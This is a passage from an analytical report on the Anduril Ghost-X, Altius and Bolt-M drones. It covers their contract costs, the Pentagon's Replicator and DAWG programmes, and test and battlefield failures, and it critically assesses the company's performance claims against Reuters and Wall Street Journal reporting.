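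Taiwan's own contract notice is better evidence. Yu and Lin (2024), in *Taiwan expected to take delivery of U.S. attack drones by 2030*, gave the price as NT$3.53 billion, then about $110 million, or little more than a third of the American estimate. That is roughly $377,000 per munition, which is still too high for the munition alone because the price also covers "related equipment" (Taipei Times, 2024).

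An Altius-600M-V appears to cost 26 times as much as a Bolt-M based on the American estimate, but between nine and ten times as much based on the contract price. The Altius also has a far longer range.

Taiwan's proposed second purchase shows the same problem. The $1.1 billion estimate works out to about $541,000 for each of the 2,032 aircraft, roughly half the average in the first estimate, even though three-quarters of them are the larger 700M. The lower average does not mean that the price of an Altius has halved, because the cost of training and support is spread over seven times as many aircraft and both estimates are ceilings.

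### How Replicator chose its drones

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator in August 2023. She wanted American forces to have several thousand attritable autonomous systems within two years to counter China's military build-up. She also wanted to give the Pentagon a repeatable way to buy such systems quickly. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, led the work.

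Replicator mostly sped up purchases that the armed services were already considering. Its second group of selections drew on drones already in Pentagon competitions, Rosenberg reported. The services had written requirements for these drones and had begun to evaluate them, so Replicator could skip much of the early work and pay for more of them sooner.

It is hard to tell how many Ghost-Xs exist because of Replicator, since the Army would probably have bought some anyway. The Army approved its requirement for a company-level drone in June 2023, two months before Replicator existed. It chose Ghost-X in September 2024, two months before Hicks announced the drone as a Replicator selection. DIU had by then given the Army extra money to speed up the programme, but the Army did not say how much.

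Hicks announced the second group, known as Replicator 1.2, in mid-November 2024. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024) lists Ghost-X, Altius-600 and the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force project for a modular aircraft for testing new components and weapons. Anduril was one of four companies building prototypes for that project. Bolt is not on the public list, though some selections were classified.

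The Marines were almost certainly getting the armed Altius-600M, although the official text names the basic Altius-600. The text describes the drone as a loitering munition, assigns it to the Marine Corps' Organic Precision Fires programme and calls it a complement to AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, an attack drone from the first group.

A week after Hicks's announcement, DIU also chose Anduril, along with L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero, to build prototype software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of drones, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that 132 companies had submitted 165 proposals. DIU did not disclose the value of the contracts.

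Anduril's entry was a version of Lattice. In a release carried by ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), the company said the software would coordinate thousands of machines even without communications or satellite navigation. Anduril had agreed to build this capability, but the award is not evidence that it already existed. The award did give Anduril a possible role in controlling other companies' drones as well as its own.

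### Hundreds delivered, thousands promised

Replicator missed its target. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems, according to several current and former officials cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The department would not confirm the number or give a breakdown.

There is no public count of how many of Replicator's drones were Anduril's. The number can't be worked out from the contracts, because the Army's $14.4 million award covered two companies' aircraft and the Marines did not publish how many Altius drones they received through Replicator. The Marines got their 250 test Bolt-Ms through OPF-L, and no public source connects those drones to Replicator.

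Some members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information about Replicator. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said that both classified and unclassified information was lacking. It warned that this could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analysed what the initiative would achieve and cost. The lack of classified information weakens the argument that the secrecy was meant to hide plans from China, because the Pentagon could have given lawmakers classified briefings.

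T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU until the summer of 2025, gave a more favourable account at an event held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He agreed that his team had supplied hundreds of drones, but said "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the assembly line when he left.

If Allen is right, Replicator was late but had still created demand on the scale Hicks wanted. A large order can justify a new production line well before the manufacturer has delivered all the drones. But Hicks had promised that troops would have the drones by a certain date, and if a war started, they could not use drones still on order. The Pentagon has not confirmed Allen's figure or said how many of those thousands it later received.

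### The successor and its budget

The Trump administration folded Replicator into a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its budget for 2026 was $226 million. For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). That sum made up most of the more than $70 billion requested for drones and defences against them, according to DefenseScoop.

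Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular defence budget. The administration requested the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass both chambers of Congress with a simple majority. That $53.6 billion was uncertain, because several Republicans said they did not see enough support for the Pentagon's full $350 billion reconciliation request.

Congress has so far backed only the small part of the DAWG request, which is in the regular budget. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed the regular budget request. By August 2026, three of the four congressional defence committees had published their bills, and none included the reconciliation money (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation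 bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but most of that would go to operations against Iran, particularly to replacing used munitions.

None of this was final. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that Congress had not passed the annual defence policy act by early September, and Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that a reconciliation bill was still in doubt on 25 October. Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon said in June it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones.

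With $1 billion, DAWG would still have more than four times its 2026 budget. But its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September that he feared losing momentum if the group did not get "something" from the 2027 budget. He also wants the military to standardise on one or two types of drone. A special forces group he visited in Alabama was using six to eight systems, each requiring different skills. If he chose a company's drone, it could expect large orders, and its rivals might lose their existing ones.

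Marks would not say which drones DAWG is buying, because all of its systems are classified. Anduril's share of the successor programme may therefore be as hard to establish as its share of Replicator.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants to establish it by 1 October 2027. It would combine buying drones with using them in operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In the same speech, he named Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, as one of three directors of a project to identify the technologies the military will need, which gives the founder of a major supplier a say in what the Pentagon looks for. The command needs legislation, and its start-up money is also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

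## Performance in tests, exercises and the war in Ukraine

Buyers have published little about how well the drones work. Most reports of success come from Anduril itself. Most of the known failures became public on 27 November 2025, in Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*. Reuters drew on an Air Force test summary and interviews with more than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees, military officials and people who work with drones at the front in Ukraine.

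### Ghost

Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts early in the war that began in February 2022, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters. Four people said this first model performed poorly against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated the soldiers using it. The source said Anduril had misjudged how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could throw a drone off its planned route.

Anduril does not dispute that the drones struggled. Its spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the start of the war. In a longer reply, which Chomsky summarised in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that its engineers substantially redesigned Ghost using Ukrainian feedback and that Ghost-X was the result. When Anduril launched Ghost-X in September 2023, it credited British and American users. All three groups may have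 contributed.

Ghost-X reached the front in December 2023. Prior said the drone proved that Anduril had dealt with the earlier problems, and the company says it met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic-warfare tests. Anduril has not said what the standards were or by what margin the drone met them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss any Anduril equipment, citing secrecy laws, so the public case that Ghost-X works under Russian jamming depends on Anduril's own claims.

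In January 2025 the US Army's 10th Mountain Division took Ghost-X to Combined Resolve 25-1, an exercise with NATO allies at Hohenfels, Germany. A photograph on the US government site Ukraine Oversight, *A U.S. Army Anduril Ghost X medium-range reconnaissance unmanned aerial vehicle*, shows one taking off there on 14 January. Ordinary soldiers flew it. According to an earlier US Army account of the participating brigade's training, anyone with the operator's certificate may fly a Ghost-X, whatever their job.

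A video posted that month on an Army veteran's Instagram account shows a Ghost spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers during the exercise. Reuters confirmed where it was filmed. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The company also said soldiers later flew Ghost-X successfully in the same exercise.

Major Geoffrey Carmichael, a spokesperson for the Army division, told Reuters that Ghost-X had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but that units wanted improvements, "particularly power management in extreme cold". A cold battery delivers less of its energy, so the aircraft has to land sooner. Carmichael did not say how much the cold had shortened flights, which a unit in Norway or Alaska would need to know before relying on the listed flight time of 75 minutes.

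Anduril responded to the crash video with figures from the brigade that flew at Hohenfels, which logged more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights, or about half an hour per flight. This average doesn't measure endurance, since soldiers land for many reasons besides a flat battery, but they evidently didn't usually fly for the full 75 minutes. The drone was fairly reliable if the aircraft in the video was the only one to crash in those flights, but Anduril did not say how many others crashed.

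Anduril also said the brigade was "300 percent more" effective against the opposing force than units without Ghost-X. It did not define effectiveness or name the other units. The brigade was also issuing Skydio drones to each of its companies and planned to take them to Germany too, so any improvement may not be due to Ghost-X alone.

Later exercises tested Ghost-X as part of a larger system. In Hawaii in November 2025, the 25th Infantry Division used it to find targets for HIMARS rocket launchers. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army’s Ghost X drone blends high-tech recon with emerging Indo-Pacific deterrence* reported that a strike could follow within minutes. At Ivy Sting 2, an exercise with the 4th Infantry Division, Anduril connected Ghost-X and an artillery-tracking radar to the Army's new command network, according to company text in COTS Journal. These reports are evidence that soldiers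 can get useful data from the drone in flight, but they contain little information about how often it fails.

### Altius

The Army's first big trials of Altius tested coordination between drones. In 2022 it launched four waves of seven Altius-600s, and one operator directed the group as it searched for simulated enemy positions, according to The War Zone. The next year Anduril paired an unarmed Altius-600 with an armed 600M. The two looked for radio signals and found an anti-aircraft missile site. A soldier marked it as hostile and authorised a strike, and the software then sent the unarmed drone to inspect the damage.

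The larger Altius-700M first flew with a live warhead in September 2023, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Anduril flew six missions, three with live warheads and three with inert ones, and reported a direct hit each time. In March 2024 it released a video of an Altius-700M striking a mock-up of a Buk, a Russian-made air-defence system. The company said it already had a customer for the munition but would not name the customer.

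Six hits out of six is a good result, but the sample is small. A weapon with a 61 percent hit rate would still hit six times in a row in about one of every 20 such series. Anduril did not say whether anyone had jammed the drones, and a Buk crew in wartime would probably have jammers nearby.

By then, Ukraine had begun to receive the smaller Altius. Two sources told Reuters that Anduril sent about 100 of them in 2023. Chomsky links these drones to a $40 million contract for Black Sea operations, but that contract was for a purchase Britain made in 2025.

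Altius drones lost contact with their operators and missed targets, The Wall Street Journal reported. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, which runs its own combat operations, stopped using them in 2024, according to Militarnyi's summary of that report, *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*.

Palmer Luckey gave a very different account on X on 6 March 2025, the day Britain announced its order. He wrote that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", some of them protected by electronic warfare, as Calibre Defence's *UK buys Altius-M loitering munitions for Ukraine* reported. He gave no list of targets that anyone could check against photographs of wrecked equipment.

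Anduril later told the press that heavy jamming early in the war left many drones hitting only 10 to 15 percent of the time. DroneXL (2026) takes this as the hit rate of Anduril's own aircraft, but Anduril's wording could also cover other makers' drones. Even if the rate applies to Altius, Luckey could still be right. At 15 percent, a hundred drones would score 15 hits, and each hit would have to destroy about $13 million of equipment to reach even $200 million in total. That is possible if the targets were air-defence radars and launchers, but not if they were trucks and guns.

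The British defence ministry told Reuters that the drones it bought had recently reached Ukraine's navy, "who have expressed their satisfaction with them". This is consistent with the report that the SBU had dropped Altius the year before, since the navy received later aircraft and has different targets. A ship on open water is easier to find than a vehicle under trees. But the praise is second-hand and comes from the government that chose the drone, and the ministry did not say whether the navy had yet used it in combat.

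Altius then failed in American tests. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could start flying and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second one spiralled down and crashed in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters took these details from the Air Force's test summary, which makes them the best-documented failures of any of the three families. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed the demonstration took place but declined to comment further.

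The Pentagon announced the Air Force's Altius order on the same day, which DroneXL (2025) emphasized. But the Air Force had awarded the contract the month before, so the timing of the announcement does not show that it bought the drones despite the crashes.

Prior called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests. In its longer reply, the company said a software fault had made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously during checks at a separate site. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and an Altius flew successfully two days later. It is unclear how this relates to the two crashes, since a recoiling tube would not obviously explain why one aircraft dived and another spiralled.

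Brian Schimpf gave Fortune (2026) another explanation for the poor record in Ukraine. He said Anduril designed Altius for launch from aircraft because American forces usually fight far from their bases, whereas Ukraine needed cheap drones that it could launch from the ground and build in huge numbers. He is probably right about what Ukraine wanted. Deputy Prime Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made.

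But the launch method does not explain why a drone loses its radio link an hour later, and Anduril advertises Altius as suitable for launch from land, sea or air. The Eglin test was an air launch, the use Schimpf says the designers had in mind.

An Apache helicopter launched an Altius-700 for the first time in April 2026, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026). A Black Hawk launched Altius drones that August at Project Convergence, during three days of trials in the heat of the Mojave Desert. Taiwan might have independent results, but its army declined to comment on how the drones performed. The army told Reuters in 2025 that it had received 131 of them.

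### Bolt-M

The Marine Corps tested Bolt-M for 13 months from December 2024 and received more than 250 of them in that time. Anduril's Dan Leighton told TWZ that the Marines flew it in a range of conditions, checked that it could withstand the environment and trained skilled and unskilled operators. Some who tried it came straight from the stock room. Anduril said the drone had shown its endurance, payload and range against several kinds of target, Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal.

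Neither Anduril nor the Marine Corps has published scores. The Marines later ordered more than 600, which is indirect evidence that the results were acceptable, though they also ordered a rival drone from the same programme. They may be getting a different aircraft from the one they tested. Leighton said Anduril had supplied them with the original version and has since developed a second, mainly to make it easier to build after early production problems with gaskets and cable routing. He said the second version also performs somewhat better.

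On 22 April 2026, the Marine Corps announced that the OPF-Light programme had completed its initial operational test and evaluation, a formal trial in which ordinary users operate a system under realistic conditions (Vander Velde, 2026, *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light*). Marines planned missions, launched the drones, then found and identified targets. They only simulated the attacks. The Marine Corps called the test a success, but its announcement includes no hit rate, number of flights or number of failures.

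The announcement also does not specify whether the Marines used Bolt-M or Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1. The service has ordered 600 Rogue 1s for $42.5 million, according to NTSA. A photograph shows Marines testing a loitering munition at Camp Pendleton in California on 28 January 2026, before Anduril was due to start deliveries under its new contract. They could have been using Bolt-Ms left over from the 13 months of trials, Rogue 1s, or both. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the programme passed, but weak evidence about Bolt-M.

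Tyler Hall, a programme official, said the service releases a system early, once it is safe, and lets Marines help refine it. By then, two units had used inert versions to work out how the weapon fitted into their manoeuvres, and live warheads were due to reach units in June. No Marine unit appears to have published results with live warheads by early December.

Leighton would not say whether anyone has used Bolt-M in combat. He argues that it should do better than the first-person-view drones common in Ukraine, because one user told him that up to 80 percent of those were sometimes lost on a strike mission. But a low success rate matters less for a cheap weapon. The average cost of one Bolt-M under the Marine contract would buy 26 first-person-view drones at $1,500 each, and if a fifth of them got through, that would be about five hits.

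Bolt-M compares better for a squad on foot, which can carry only a few drones and may have no trained pilot. Leighton also says two hits from small drones may only damage a target that one larger warhead would destroy. He gives no test results for this, and Anduril has published no hit rate for Bolt-M.

### Anduril's defence

After Reuters asked for comment, Anduril published an essay, titled "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built" according to the newsletter Defense Tech Signals. In it, the company admits that it fails "a lot" and says it does so deliberately. It says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that reporters picked out a handful of bad ones. Anduril compares these to a Starship rocket exploding at launch, which looks terrible but teaches the engineers something.

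This is a fair answer to some of the criticism. Engineers test an aircraft to find faults before anyone's life depends on it, and a programme with no crashes would probably be avoiding the difficult tests. Ghost-X also supports the argument. The first Ghost did badly, Anduril changed the design, and by the company's count American soldiers in 13 units have since flown the new one for more than 1,200 hours. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) concluded that Anduril is doing very well if failed tests are the worst thing critics can find.

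Failures in combat are more serious than failed tests. Ukrainian forces used Ghost and Altius in the war, where soldiers relying on a drone may die if it loses its link. Anduril has called Altius battle-ready, so customers can reasonably expect the company to have found the serious faults already. The argument that failures are a normal part of development is also weaker for Altius than for a new design, because American forces had been flying versions of it for years before the crashes at Eglin.

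The Ghost-X crash at Hohenfels happened during an exercise, Combined Resolve, rather than in combat, and the Army said it expected some failures when units experiment with new equipment. But the exercise was more than a prototype test. The Army had chosen Ghost-X for its infantry companies four months earlier, and the drone crashed close to soldiers.

Anduril also argues that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late, but that depends on what is missing. Troops can put up with a drone that is awkward to pack or flies for ten minutes less than promised. If it lacks resistance to jamming, however, it may be useless against Russia or China, the enemies for which the Pentagon most wants such weapons. Anduril says it has kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously, at its own expense, to deal with this problem and send out software updates as conditions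 change.

Schimpf told Albergotti that established arms makers were "fighting dirty" to hold back a competitor, as they had once done with SpaceX. Those companies do have a motive, but Reuters did not list them among its sources. Both aircraft crashed at Eglin whether or not a competitor tipped off the reporters, and the Air Force, which was buying the drone, gave the account of the crashes.

### Flight hours and failure rates

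Prior told Reuters that Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments. She did not say how those flights went, and a failure rate can't be calculated from flight hours without the number of attempts and failures.

The same 2,000 hours could reflect very different failure rates. With a hypothetical 20 crashes, the rate would be 4 percent if flights averaged four hours (500 flights), but 0.5 percent if they averaged half an hour (4,000 flights). Anduril has not published the actual number of crashes, and Reuters could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed.

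Flight hours also don't show the most important failures. An Altius that dives 8,000 feet into the ground adds perhaps a minute to the total, while one that circles all afternoon without incident adds four hours. An hour's flight by an armed Altius counts the same whether it hits or misses its target. The total also combines reconnaissance drones with munitions, and flights on test ranges with flights in the war in Ukraine, where the jamming is far worse.

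To judge the Altius as a weapon, a buyer would need to know how many drones operators tried to launch and how many of those flew properly, kept their link or managed without it, and hit the chosen target. The buyer would need separate figures for each version, and for flights with and without jamming. Anduril and the American forces must have much of this data for their own tests, but some of the data on drones sent to Ukraine may exist only in the records of the units that flew them.
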